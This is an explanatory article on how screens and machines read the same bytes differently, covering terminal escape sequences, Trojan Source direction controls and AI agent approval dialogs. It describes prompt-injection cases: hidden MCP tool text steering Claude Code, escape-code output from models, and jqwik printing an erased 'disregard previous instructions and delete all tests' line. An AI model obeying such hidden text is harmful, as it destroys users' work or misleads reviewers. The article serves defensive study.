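# When a reviewer's screen shows something other than what the machine runs

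## Why a screen and a machine can read the same file differently

People approve software, commands and documents by looking at them. A programmer reads a colleague's change on a web page before accepting it, and an administrator reads a command before pressing Enter. They are judging an image that one program produced from a stored file. A different program then acts on the file, without using the image. This usually makes no difference. A display mismatch occurs when what the reviewer sees differs in a way that matters from what the machine acts on, so the reviewer gets something they did not agree to.

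The problem is older than AI. In July 2000, a fraud used a web address that differed from PayPal's only in having a capital I in place of the lowercase l. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* lists it as one of the earliest documented examples. The problem now also arises with language models, which read files that people have only glanced at and propose commands that people approve from a short prompt.

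### From bytes to a picture

A file is a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. To treat the bytes as text, a program needs an encoding, a rule that turns them into code points. A code point is the number that Unicode, the worldwide standard for text, assigns to a character. For example, U+0041 is the capital A. Unicode 18.0, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) released in September, covers 172,808 characters.

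The same byte can stand for different characters, depending on the encoding. *What is a character encoding, and why should I care?*, a beginners' guide from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of the byte 233, which means the French é in one older character set and the Cyrillic щ in another. Unicode gives the two letters separate numbers, 233 and 1097, and UTF-8, the most widely used encoding on the web, writes each of them as two bytes. The first step in displaying a file, turning its bytes into characters, therefore depends on which encoding the program uses.

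A code point also has no shape. The shape on the screen is a glyph, which comes from a font, and Unicode deliberately leaves glyphs out. According to *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, a font and its rendering process "define an arbitrary mapping from Unicode characters to glyphs". Under the standard, two programs that display the same plain text should both produce legible results, but the results need not look alike. The file stores characters in logical order, roughly the order in which someone would type them, and the display software rearranges them where Hebrew or Arabic stands next to English.

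Rendering turns stored bytes into what appears on a screen. Boucher and Anderson describe it in four steps: the software interprets the bytes as code points, looks up the characters, applies any control characters (which give instructions about the text instead of standing for letters), and draws the font's glyphs.

A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run, skips the later steps because it doesn't need a font or a window. Boucher and Anderson note that compilers do not typically process formatting controls before they parse the code. A shell, the program that accepts typed commands, likewise takes a string of characters and starts the programs they name. A language model receives tokens, which are numbers that another program assigns to short runs of the character sequence. If two letters look identical on the screen but have different code points,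 the model gets different input for each.

Language models are a partial exception, since many of them accept images. An application can turn a document into pictures of its pages and show those to the model. But *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) reports that most applications extract the text instead, because extraction is about a hundred times cheaper. A service may also switch between methods. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) found that one commercial web chat showed no trace of extracted text with short PDFs but did with longer ones.

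### Where people do the reviewing

Programmers mostly review each other's work in a diff, a view of the lines that a proposed change adds and removes. A diff shows a little of the surrounding code but not the rest of the project. A terminal is the text window in which people type commands and read the output. When it receives certain strings of characters, called escape sequences, it changes colour or moves the cursor instead of printing them.

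A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that uses tools to edit files and run commands for a developer. Many agents can stop before a risky step and open an approval dialog, which asks a person to allow the action. An example in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and a question asking whether to proceed. The person can agree once, agree to all future commands of that form, agree and hand later decisions to an automatic mode, or refuse. Most of the 15 systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people supervise agents, ask about one command or call at a time.

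OpenAI distinguishes the approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask for approval, from the sandbox mode, which sets what Codex is technically able to do. A sandbox limits the damage whether or not the person understood the question, while an approval dialog protects them only to the extent that they can tell from it what will happen.

Some agents now ask for approval much less often. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in an automatic mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. Anthropic advises against using this mode to replace review of sensitive operations. People therefore make fewer decisions in the approval dialog, but those decisions are generally more important.

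Prompt injection is text that a model reads in a web page, an e-mail, a comment in a source file or other material, and follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions; there is "only ever 'next token'". It concludes that nobody may ever be able to rule out such attacks completely.

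### The problem stated exactly

Let b be the bytes under review. Write R(b) for what the screen displays and E(b) for what the machine does with the same bytes. Deception is possible when there are two inputs, b and b′, for which

R(b) = R(b′) in the reader's eyes, but E(b) ≠ E(b′).

The reader looks at the picture on the screen, takes the file to be b′ and approves it, but the machine holds b. This can also happen by accident, for example through a keyboard layout mistake.

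The letter Ü is a harmless example. Unicode can encode it as the single code point U+00DC, which takes two bytes in UTF-8, or as a plain U (U+0055) followed by a combining diaeresis (U+0308), which takes three. The standard treats the two as equivalent, and a good font draws them identically, so R(b) = R(b′). A program that compares bytes will still treat them as different, so its search for a German surname encoded one way will miss every file that uses the other. A program that first converts all text to one agreed form will find both.

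As the Ü shows, E depends on the program as much as on the file. R likewise depends on the viewer, the font and the width of the window. Because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently, Li defines the human view of a document relative to a particular application. A reviewer who has checked a change in an editor with good warnings has learned little about how it looks to a colleague on a web page. Pictures are also compared "in the reader's eyes", so two that differ by a few pixels can still count as equal if a person at the end of a working day would not notice the difference.

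Only some differences in E matter. For documents, Liu and Ming identify these with two requirements, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that the text that reaches the machine contains no material claim that the visible page lacks or contradicts. Completeness means that the text includes everything visible whose absence would change the result of the task.

Programs can fail the second requirement too. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) describes a short piece of C code that appears on screen as a comment followed, on the next line, by a safety check that stops the function if it has received a null pointer. The editor treats the character between the two lines as a line break, but C does not, so the compiler reads the check as part of the comment and leaves it out of the program. The consortium recommends that languages and editors recognise the same line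 endings.

### What the person misses, and who reads it

Display mismatches can go in two directions. In one, the person misses something that will execute, as with the C program above or a command whose dangerous part lies beyond the edge of the window. Once the person has agreed, the bytes determine what the compiler or shell does.

In the other direction, the person misses something that a language model will read. Li gives the example of a budget spreadsheet with a cell that holds 1,000,000 but is formatted to show figures in thousands, so Excel displays $1,000. Common extraction tools ignore the format and pass on the stored number. A manager therefore approves $1,000, while the model reports 1,000,000. In the terms above, b′ is the spreadsheet that the manager believes is open, in which the cell holds 1,000.

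Li tested five such attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, and each of the eight systems was misled by at least one. The number-format trick misled all four assistants and three of the four agents in at least nine trials out of ten. None of the files contained an instruction, so this was not prompt injection, and software that looks for injected instructions had nothing to find. Li's fix, a program called Prism, uses the file's markup to work out what a person would see and gives the model only that. The attacks may not fool someone who compares the model's answer with the displayed document, so they are most dangerous where one person inspects the file and another relies on the answer.

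PDFs have the same weakness, because the format stores the drawing of a character separately from the record of which character it is. Liu and Ming collected 25 ways in which the page and the extracted text can differ, and tried them on seven commercial services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12, and the worst to 21. The result depended mainly on the software that prepared the document for the model. The same model could receive different text from the same PDF, depending on whether the user reached it through a web chat or a programming interface. A more capable model therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because it may never receive the page that the person saw.

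The effects of this second direction are less certain than those of the first. A compiler would process hidden text, but a model may ignore it or point it out. With a coding agent, though, one direction can lead to the other. Text the developer never saw can lead the model to propose a harmful command, which the developer then has to recognise as harmful in an approval dialog.

### Stages at which the picture and the bytes can part

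A mismatch can arise at several points between the file and the reader's judgement.

| Stage | What happens there | What the reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Control codes | The display obeys some characters instead of printing them | Text that an instruction has erased or overwritten; a line that is really part of a comment |
| Ordering | The display rearranges text that mixes writing directions | The order in which the machine takes the characters |
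| Glyph choice | The font supplies a shape for each character, or none | A letter from another alphabet; a character that draws nothing |
| Layout and cropping | The viewer fits the content to a window, folds parts away or reformats values | Whatever lies outside the frame; the stored value behind a formatted one |
| Summary | A description stands in for the action | Any difference between the description and the action |
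| Resolution of names | The system looks up what a name, path or link refers to | The file, program or website that the action really reaches |

The first three stages concern single characters, and every Unicode feature involved exists for a good reason. Hebrew needs reordering because it is written right to left. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek each need their own o, although most fonts draw the three alike. Boucher and Anderson exploited the ordering stage to make one program appear on the screen as another. Banning the characters responsible would also ban much of the world's writing.

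When the screen shows a summary, R(b) no longer depends on b alone, but also on whoever writes the summary. In an approval dialog, that is often the agent, whose trustworthiness is in question. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) builds a definition of honest approval around this difficulty.

Name resolution is easy to overlook because everything on the screen can be accurate. The command `npm test` in Anthropic's sample dialog runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test". What it lists varies by folder and could be any command, not just a set of tests, so E depends on the state of the machine as well as on b. Claude Code accounts for name resolution in a mode that lets the agent write files inside the working folder without asking. According to Anthropic, the program first checks where each path leads, because a file name inside the folder can be a link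 to somewhere outside it.

### Code that is visible but hard to understand

Obfuscated code is a different problem because the screen shows every character, but the programmer has written the code so that readers will fail to understand it. Boucher and Anderson mention competitions in "underhanded" code, where programmers try to hide a flaw in a program that looks innocent. One common trick is to replace the sign that compares two values with the sign that assigns one, a visible change that readers usually miss.

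A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine a careful person copying by hand exactly what the screen shows. If the copy would behave differently from the original, there is a display mismatch. Otherwise, the display was faithful and the difficulty lies in understanding what it shows. Retyping the C program above would produce a working safety check, which the original lacks, whereas retyping an underhanded program would usually reproduce its flaw. Another trick from the competitions, replacing digits with letters, can cause either problem, depending on how the font draws a small l and a 1.

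Weng lists both misleading summaries and encoded commands, which look like random letters until the machine decodes them, as ways for an approval to fail. The effect on the person approving may be the same, but the remedies differ. A better display can correct a false summary or reveal a hidden character, but an encoded command is already shown in full, so the reader needs a tool that decodes it. `npm test` doesn't fit either case well, because a reader can copy it correctly and understand what it says without knowing what it will run.

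## Control sequences that let printed text alter a terminal

The report that a command such as `npm test` prints can contain instructions to the terminal as well as text, because both reach the terminal in one stream of characters. The instructions are escape sequences, which normally begin with the escape character (number 27 in Unicode). This arrangement dates from the hardware terminals of the 1970s, which were a screen and a keyboard on a cable, so an instruction to clear the screen had to travel down the same cable as the text. Today's terminal windows imitate those machines, which is why programmers also call them terminal emulators. Their developers have since added sequences for window titles, clickable links and the clipboard.

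Most escape sequences are useful. Test reports use them to show failures in red, and progress bars use them to redraw one line instead of printing a hundred. But programs also print text that outsiders wrote, such as file names, log entries and replies from web servers. If a program prints that text unchanged, the terminal executes any escape sequences in it, because the terminal cannot distinguish them from the program's own.

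### How printed text can mislead a reader

A control sequence can hide text by setting it to the background colour, and some terminals also have a setting that makes text invisible. Sequences that move the cursor back let later text cover earlier text, so the reader sees only the later text. The backspace character can do this on a small scale. Other sequences erase a line or the whole screen. Links have a label separate from the address, as on a web page, so a label can show a bank's address while a click opens a different site.

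Until version 0.49.1, Inspektor Gadget, a tool for observing what programs do inside containers (isolated environments on a shared machine), printed file names that could alter the operator's terminal. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes a demonstration. A program in a container first read the file in which Linux keeps its password hashes, and the tool reported this correctly. The program then created a file whose name contained cursor movements. When the tool printed that name, the terminal moved back and overwrote the earlier line, so the operator saw a harmless settings file listed in place of the password file. The tool's JSON output, which is meant for other programs, already neutralised such characters.

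In 2026, the chat system Mattermost fixed a related flaw that let an ordinary message draw a fake prompt in an administrator's terminal or replace the clipboard's contents.

All of these tricks leave the printed characters intact. If a program saves its output to a file, the file keeps both the hidden sentence and the control sequence that hid it, so output that looks clean in a terminal can look suspicious in a log.

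### When displaying text is enough to run a command

In the cases above, the terminal works as its designers intended, and the harm depends on what the reader does next. Sometimes, however, displaying text causes the terminal itself to write a file or run a command. In the notation used earlier, displaying b is then enough to bring about E(b) without giving the reader a chance to refuse.

H D Moore described both kinds of danger in Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003). He wrote that nothing in the paper was new, since people had been attacking terminals with hostile text for over ten years, but he added a survey of nine terminal emulators then in use. Two of them, rxvt and Eterm, supported a sequence that saved the window's contents to a file. Because an attacker could also control those contents, displaying hostile text could put a file of the attacker's choosing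 on the user's computer. The developers of xterm, the standard terminal on many Unix systems, had already disabled an equivalent feature over security concerns.

Moore's other main finding was that, in several terminals, printed text could place a command on the user's command line. A program can query a terminal for information such as its window size, and the terminal sends the reply through the channel that normally carries the user's typing. These terminals would also report the window's title, which any printed text could set. The title then appeared on the command line as though the user had typed it. It ran only if the user pressed Enter, but Moore described ways to hide the command and prompt the user to press the key. In PuTTY, a terminal for Windows, the title reached the command line, but he found no way to hide it.

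An attacker can deliver such text without access to the victim's computer. In a fictional example from Moore's paper, an administrator keeps a web server's error log open in a terminal. An attacker requests a page whose name contains control sequences, the server copies the name into its log, and the terminal executes the sequences. The example uses Apache, which at the time did sanitize its access logs but allowed escape characters into its error logs.

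Most terminals later disabled title reporting by default. In 2022 and 2023, David Leadbeater audited terminals with support from a quantitative research firm and found ten flaws that could let an attacker run code. Each received a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* (2023) reports that the affected terminals covered nearly all platforms, including mobile phones. ConEmu, a terminal for Windows, still reported its title and, unlike the terminals of 2003, allowed the title to contain a line break, which had the same effect in the reply as the user pressing Enter.

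Another of the ten repeated a flaw that xterm's developers had fixed in 2008. They had corrected the program but not its documentation, and the developers of several other terminals, including iTerm2 for the Mac, then reproduced the flaw by following the documentation. Leadbeater combined the iTerm2 flaw with a small web server that comes with Python and that many developers run in a terminal while they work. The server printed incoming requests without removing control sequences, so a single outside request could stop the server and run commands in the developer's shell.

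Running code this way usually takes two failures, a program that prints untrusted text unchanged and a terminal that responds to it unsafely. Updating the terminal can correct the second failure, but it doesn't prevent an overwritten log line or a false link, because the terminal isn't at fault in those cases.

### How the problem reached AI tools

A language model can write escape sequences as well as read them. In December 2024, shortly after Leon Derczynski described how models can output the escape character, Johann Rehberger tested the effect on a terminal in *Terminal DiLLMa*. He wrote a small command-line program that sent a file or web page to an OpenAI model and printed the model's summary straight to the terminal. When the page contained a prompt injection, the summary included escape sequences that changed the terminal's colour, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the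 terminal beep.

Rehberger then tried the more harmful sequences. One put a link in the summary with data from the user's conversation in its address, although the terminal in the VS Code editor asked for confirmation before opening it. Another wrote a command to the clipboard. Most of the terminals he tested removed the final line break when the user pasted the command, which kept it from running immediately, but some did not. Some attacks took several attempts. The vulnerable program was his own demonstration, so the work established a risk to this type of program but did not measure how many real products shared it.

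*Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2025, describes a problem with how Claude Code, a product that many developers used, handled the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and the model reads both a tool's description and its output. The company found that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter escape sequences out of either. The terminal hid text from the user that the model would read, which is the reverse of Rehberger's case, where the model's own output disturbed the terminal.

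Trail of Bits built a tool that returned an ordinary description of the user's computers. The description included a statement that Windows machines had to download their Python packages from a particular server, but it was printed in white on a white background, so the user saw a small gap in the text. When the user later asked a question, Claude Code recommended that server, which in a real attack would have belonged to the attacker.

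The company also gave examples of three other effects. In the first, a report of a clean security scan overwrote an instruction to send the user's private settings to an outsider. In the second, the text included a request for a backdoor in the user's software, followed by control sequences that cleared the screen and added blank lines so that the gap looked like normal scrolling. The third was a login link with a false label. The white text would have been visible on a dark terminal, but overwriting and erasing hide text on any background.

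Trail of Bits called for standard filtering in the software kits used to build MCP tools, and warned that other coding agents might have the same weakness. A March 2026 case involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, supports that warning. OpenClaw showed a tool's title in its approval prompts and permission logs, and the title could contain escape sequences. According to GCVE, a tool's author could use these to falsify the terminal text around the approval question. The developers now clean the titles before using them, and have widened a filter that had caught only some kinds of sequence. The flaw was rated moderate in severity, but it affected the text people relied on when deciding whether to allow an action.

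### The hidden line in jqwik

The best-known case so far was the work of a library's own maintainer. On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link published version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a Java library that tests a program by running it on many generated inputs. Whenever the tests ran, the new version printed an instruction for AI agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It then printed a control sequence to erase that line from the terminal.

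A developer who ran the tests in a terminal saw nothing unusual, so checking the new version by hand before letting an agent use it would have raised no concern. Coding agents commonly capture a command's output as plain characters and add it to the model's input. The erasing instruction has no effect in captured text, so the model received the whole sentence. The sentence also remained in the logs of automated build systems.

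Two days after the release, the Java developer Ramon Batllet noticed the hidden line in an automated build log. He examined the library and traced the line to a method whose name indicated that it printed a message for coding agents. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the release notes had not mentioned the line. Batllet raised the matter with Link and Anthropic.

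Link explained in the release notes that AI coding agents were not meant to use the project at all, that the line was there to discourage them, and that he erased it "in order to not disturb the reading experience for human readers". Earlier in the year he had published a long essay accusing generative AI of harming education, creativity, democracy and the environment. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* reports that when a journalist asked about jqwik, he replied that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer.

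Batllet accepted that a developer may exclude agents, or test whether they respect the exclusion, but objected to an order to destroy work with no warning and no way to opt out. Batllet argued that if an agent obeyed, the loss would fall on the person whose files it deleted, not on the agent, which has no interests of its own. Another participant in the discussion called the line childish, and a third questioned whether it was legal everywhere.

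OSnews sided with Link and complained that the reports about the line were long and written by AI. Some commenters on Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* argued that an agent that deletes files because of a sentence in a test report was already dangerous, and that jqwik had helped its users by exposing it. Others called the line malware.

The supporters have a point about agents, but it does not justify hiding the line. A visible, harmless line would have tested an agent just as well. Erasing the line made no difference to the agent and took away a person's chance to notice it first.

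There is little sign that the line did any damage. Claude Code pointed it out the first time Batllet's tests ran, refused to act on it and found where it came from. In early June, Snyk judged that the real impact looked limited but warned that a weaker agent might have obeyed the line. Snyk also noted that the case fits poorly into the CVE system, which records accidental defects, because Link wrote the line on purpose and released it in the normal way.

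The project soon told people on its website to stop using version 1.10.0. Its replacement, 1.10.1, still prints a line for agents. According to jqwik's user guide, the line now says that AI agents must not use the library and should ignore all its test results. The software erases the line from the terminal only if the user turns this on in the settings. An agent that obeyed the new line would delete nothing, but it might overlook a failed test and present broken code as finished.

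### Filtering text before it reaches the terminal

A program can prevent these effects by neutralising control characters before it prints text from an outside source. The simplest method is to replace every escape character with a visible placeholder, as Trail of Bits recommends. The rest of each sequence then appears as a few stray symbols. Text that would have been white appears in the normal colour, and a line that would have covered another appears after it.

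The company reasons that every sequence recognised by modern terminals begins with the escape character. That is nearly true, but a few terminals also accept single characters that begin an instruction without it, and the backspace character works without any sequence. G-Research's stricter rule is to neutralise every control character except tabs and line breaks.

Some programs delete the whole control sequence, which leaves clean text but removes the evidence that somebody tried to hide something. Rehberger's functions instead print a visible symbol for each control character, so the reader can see both the text and the attempt to disguise it. The Unix command `cat`, which prints a file to the terminal, does the same with the option `-v`. Without the option, it passes the characters on unchanged, so a suspicious log can alter the terminal of an administrator who inspects it with plain `cat`.

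Many developers would not accept losing all formatting. *Terminal DiLLMa* suggests neutralising everything by default and allowing only the characters that a program needs. Colour codes are the obvious ones to allow, but the Trail of Bits demonstration hid its white sentence with only a colour change. A program can avoid this by neutralising all control sequences in the outside text and then adding its own colours. If it has to preserve the text's colours, it must at least check that the letters are legible against the background.

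A filter that allows some sequences must also identify the end of each one at the same point as the terminal does. The 1979 standard for escape sequences does not specify what a terminal should do with a malformed one, and terminals differ. Leadbeater found such an error in `less`, which Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, normally uses to show long output a page at a time. `less` allowed link sequences but misidentified where some of them ended, so it let other instructions through with them.

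Filtering control characters can make a hidden instruction visible to a person, but the model still reads it, so the agent needs its own protection against prompt injection. Snyk recommends restricting which files an agent can change while it runs tests. Filtering also does not catch a command that uses ordinary spaces to push its dangerous part out of view.

### Whether the terminal or the program is responsible

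Developers have disagreed for decades about whether programs or terminals should guard against harmful control sequences. Moore thought that ideally every program would clean its output, but that users could not be sure every tool on a computer did so. He therefore placed the responsibility on the terminal, and wanted any feature that gave access to files or the command line switched off by default.

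The standard catalogue of software weaknesses, by contrast, places the weakness in the program that prints to the terminal. Its entry CWE-150 describes a product that receives input and passes it to another component without neutralising the control sequences in it. GCVE lists 156 vulnerabilities under the entry, though some have nothing to do with terminals. In one of these, a login page accepted a default administrator account when the user added an unprintable character to the account's name.

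Each side has sometimes declined to act. Leadbeater told Microsoft that `nslookup`, a Windows tool for looking up internet addresses, printed control characters from the replies it received, but Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability. ConEmu's developer fixed the version of the title flaw that needed no action from the user, but as of October 2023 had not fixed cases where an attacker could trick the user into running a command. A similar flaw in `kubectl`, the command-line tool for the container manager Kubernetes, had been public since 2021 but remained unfixed until Leadbeater repaired it himself.

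Git for Windows, a good test of the two positions, came with `less` and a terminal called mintty, which had nearly the same flaw as iTerm2. An attacker could put hostile text in a project's history, and anyone who viewed that history with the ordinary `git log` command would run the attacker's commands. Git's own code was not at fault. Either a correct filter in `less` or a correct terminal would have stopped the attack, but the default installation had neither. Since neither project could count on the other to fix its flaw, both had reason to fix their own.

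The terminal can do much less to prevent deception, because it cannot determine whether a control sequence that clears the screen comes from a text editor, which needs it, or from a line in a hostile log. Only the program that prints the text can distinguish the parts that came from outside. Terminal developers are therefore responsible for making sure that displaying text never runs a command, but preventing misleading output is up to each program's developers.

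jqwik shows a limit to this division. The program that printed the line was the one that wanted it hidden, so asking its author to filter the output would have been useless, and the terminal erased the line exactly as it should. The only software that could have helped was whatever passed the output along, such as the build tool that started the tests. A coding agent is in the same position whenever it runs a command and shows the result to its user. If it neutralises the control characters first, the user can read the same sentence that the model receives.

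## Direction controls that reorder source code on the screen

The filters described above look for characters that a terminal interprets as commands. Unicode also has invisible characters, called direction controls, that change the order in which editors and web pages display text.

### Why mixed text needs an ordering rule

To display a line in a single script, a program usually needs only the side to start from. But a Hebrew sentence that includes an English name or a number has parts that run in opposite directions, because Hebrew is written from right to left and the name or number from left to right. If programs arranged those parts differently, the sentence's meaning could change from screen to screen. Unicode therefore specifies a single procedure for all programs to follow, called the bidirectional algorithm.

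The algorithm determines direction from the characters themselves. Latin letters run left to right, and Hebrew and Arabic letters run right to left. Spaces and most punctuation marks take their direction from neighbouring characters. A number keeps its digits in order but can join a right-to-left stretch as a unit. The algorithm mirrors brackets and signs such as < in right-to-left text, so an opening bracket still faces the words it encloses.

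These rules suit ordinary prose, but they can make code misleading even when nobody intends it. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a line with no direction controls that subtracts 100 from a variable with a Hebrew name. The file stores the name, then a minus sign, then 100. The minus sign and the number join the right-to-left stretch that the name began, so the screen shows 100, the minus sign and then the name. If the variable holds 150, the program computes 50, but someone who reads the line from left to right expects −50. A native reader of a right-to-left language may expect a different order from an English speaker, so the same display can mislead one and not the other.

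### What overrides and isolates do

Writers can use direction controls to correct the algorithm's default order when it is wrong. Boucher and Anderson list nine controls that matter for source code. In their simplest example, a file stores the letters a b c between two invisible controls, and the screen shows c b a. An override can produce this effect because it forces everything after it, including English letters, to run in one direction.

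An isolate marks off a stretch of text as a block. The display orders the text inside the block separately, then places the block as a unit. If a right-to-left stretch contains abc and def as two blocks, the screen shows def first and abc second, with both still readable. Isolates are therefore especially useful to an attacker, because they can move words without reversing the letters into gibberish. An attacker can nest isolates to rearrange a line almost at will.

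The nine controls also include embeddings, which set a direction for a stretch of text without overriding the direction of its individual letters, and two characters that close the others. An unclosed control stops working at the end of the line.

### Why a compiler lets the characters through

A direction control placed at random in a program usually causes an error, because the compiler treats it as part of the code. But most compilers accept direction controls in comments and strings. A comment is a note for human readers, which the compiler skips. A string is text that the program stores or prints, and it must be able to hold text in any language.

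The bidirectional algorithm, which orders text for display, works on lines and paragraphs, whereas the C language divides text at the boundaries of comments and strings (Red Hat, 2022). A direction control left open inside a comment can therefore shift where the comment's end marker appears on the screen, so the reader sees the comment end somewhere other than where the compiler ends it.

Boucher and Anderson's technique, which they named Trojan Source, arranges this so that the line on the screen is also valid code. They describe three effects:

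- In an early return, a function stops sooner than it appears to, because the instruction to stop looks like part of a comment or string.
- In commenting-out, a piece of code that appears to be active, such as a check on the user's rights, is really inside a comment and never runs.
- In a stretched string, text that appears to follow a string really belongs to it, so a comparison with an apparently identical string fails.

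Unicode had documented direction controls since its first version in 1991, according to Davis and colleagues, and criminals had already used them to disguise the file types of e-mail attachments. The new step was to make one working program look like another, which left no broken line for a reviewer to notice. The controls also survive copying and pasting, so a developer who copies a few lines from a website can copy the controls too.

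### Tests in twelve languages and thirteen viewers

Boucher and Anderson wrote demonstrations in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, assembly and Solidity. Each program appeared on the screen to print nothing, but when it ran, it printed that the user was an administrator. Only Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, already had any defence. Its compiler rejected overrides and embeddings but had no rule for isolates, so the attack still worked. The technique also worked in a Chinese and an Israeli text standard, so it does not depend on UTF-8.

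"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" reports October 2021 tests of ten code editors and three websites for storing and reviewing code (GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab) on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the deceptive version of the code on all three systems. The websites did so in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, but in Safari the text appeared in the wrong order. Emacs showed the deceptive version on Windows and Ubuntu but displayed underscores on macOS. IntelliJ and Notepad++ displayed the direction controls, which revealed the trick.

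Direction controls left some visible clues. Editors usually colour comments differently from code, and the colours sometimes looked odd near a control. The cursor could also jump as it moved along an affected line. Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice these clues, let alone investigate them. An attacker could also try several versions in the editor the target used and choose the least conspicuous.

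### The disclosure and the search of existing code

The two researchers began reporting the problem on 25 July 2021 and agreed to publish nothing for 99 days, until 1 November. They contacted nineteen companies and organisations, all of which confirmed receipt. Nine committed to a fix, and five paid rewards, averaging $2,246. Some recipients closed the report at once because it did not resemble a familiar type of vulnerability, and the researchers found that naming a specific product at risk worked best to get action. They presented the full paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023.

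Before publication, GitHub helped the researchers check whether anyone had already used the technique. It searched more than a billion public commits (recorded sets of changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021 for direction controls that a comment or string had opened but not closed. It found them in 7,444 commits, fewer than one in 130,000, and 98.8% of these results were false positives. Some came from faulty strings in languages written from right to left, and others from file paths that began with a control. The researchers suspect that developer tools had inserted most of them incorrectly.

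The other 1.2% included a test example in a security tool, JavaScript deliberately made hard to read, and programs for disguising file types. Two recipients of the confidential report had also been trying out the technique in public. None of these was a backdoor in a working product. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) reports that the Rust project searched every package version ever published in its public registry and found the characters in five packages, none of them malicious.

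Neither search covered private code, and GitHub's missed controls that someone had closed properly, so both could have missed an attack. But the technique was clearly not in wide use. The results also suggest that a warning would almost never raise a false alarm in an English-language project. False alarms are more likely in a project with Hebrew or Arabic text. Boucher and Anderson caution that the rate they found doesn't predict how a warning would perform in practice.

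### Who should act

MITRE, which runs the CVE system, recorded the vulnerability against the Unicode specification. The entry in Ubuntu (2021) marks it as disputed and rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10. The specification allows a program to adapt its display of code so that the order does not mislead. The *CVE-2021-42574* page from Debian, another version of Linux, rates the urgency of the Rust compiler's part in the problem as "unimportant".

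Compiler developers mostly agreed that their software was working correctly but disagreed about what to do next. The Rust team wrote that the issue was not a flaw in its compiler, and on the day of disclosure released a version that rejects the characters. GCC's developers wrote "This is not a compiler bug" in a *libcpp* patch that adds a warning. LLVM, another compiler project, put its checks in a separate tool, partly because checking every file would slow the compiler down. The Java team left the matter to code editors.

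The Java team's position has some logic. The compiler reads the program correctly and the display shows it wrongly, so the fix belongs in the display. Programs also generate much code that no person ever reads, and the Unicode Consortium argues that a compiler should not have to apply complicated rules about how such code looks. Separate checking programs, known as linters, already look for suspicious patterns.

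Boucher and Anderson concede that, strictly speaking, the problem lies in the language rather than the compiler, but they still want compilers to address it. They point out that C compilers already warn about a notoriously unsafe function for reading input, and that a compiler protects people whatever editor they use. Davis and colleagues recommend addressing the problem in all the tools, since the same code passes through many editors and sometimes several compilers.

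Timing is another reason to want warnings from both the compiler and the review website. The compiler warns whoever builds the program, perhaps after a reviewer has approved the change. The website can warn the reviewer before approval, but its warning doesn't cover code that arrives by another route. The compiler is a good last check, but reviewers still need an accurate display to decide whether to approve a change.

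### Rejecting the characters

The simplest remedy is to ban direction controls from source code. A programmer who needs one in a string can write its code point in ordinary characters, which the compiler or interpreter converts to the control. Rust's error messages suggest this, as does *text_direction_code_point_in_comment*, the documentation for a Dart check. The reader then sees what the string contains, and the source has no invisible character that could reorder the display.

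According to Rust's *TEXT_DIRECTION_CODEPOINT_IN_COMMENT* documentation, the compiler still denies direction controls in comments by default. In May, Lo (2026), in *Add deny-by-default text_direction_codepoint lints*, extended the policy to the file that lists a Rust project's dependencies. Comments and strings have separate checks because strings can legitimately contain these characters.

The substitute does not work in comments. Compilers don't process comments, so the written code point would remain as text and the Hebrew sentence around it would still appear in the wrong order. Boucher and Anderson therefore prefer a narrower rule that rejects only controls left open at the end of a comment or string. If all the controls in a comment are closed before it ends, they can rearrange the comment's own words but not the code outside it. Since version 12, GCC has warned about unclosed controls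 by default, and a stricter optional setting warns about every control, closed or not.

Even the narrower rule produced a false alarm, in the free office suite LibreOffice. GCC's first version also counted controls that a programmer had written visibly as code points. LibreOffice builds some of its text in pieces, so one string can open a control that another closes. Developers were discussing the problem by January 2022, according to GCC's *-Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs* (2022). The message describing the repair, archived by Sourceware, calls the warning "overzealous" because editors do not normally convert a written code point into the character. GCC now checks written code points only if the user asks.

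### Showing the characters or warning about them

Review sites and editors can make direction controls visible without changing the file. Bitbucket displays them as code points, and hovering over one shows a note that such characters can obscure malicious code, according to a help page from Bitbucket's maker, Atlassian. GitLab and VS Code also mark them. Emacs highlights suspicious-looking uses, and vim already showed the code points by default before the disclosure.

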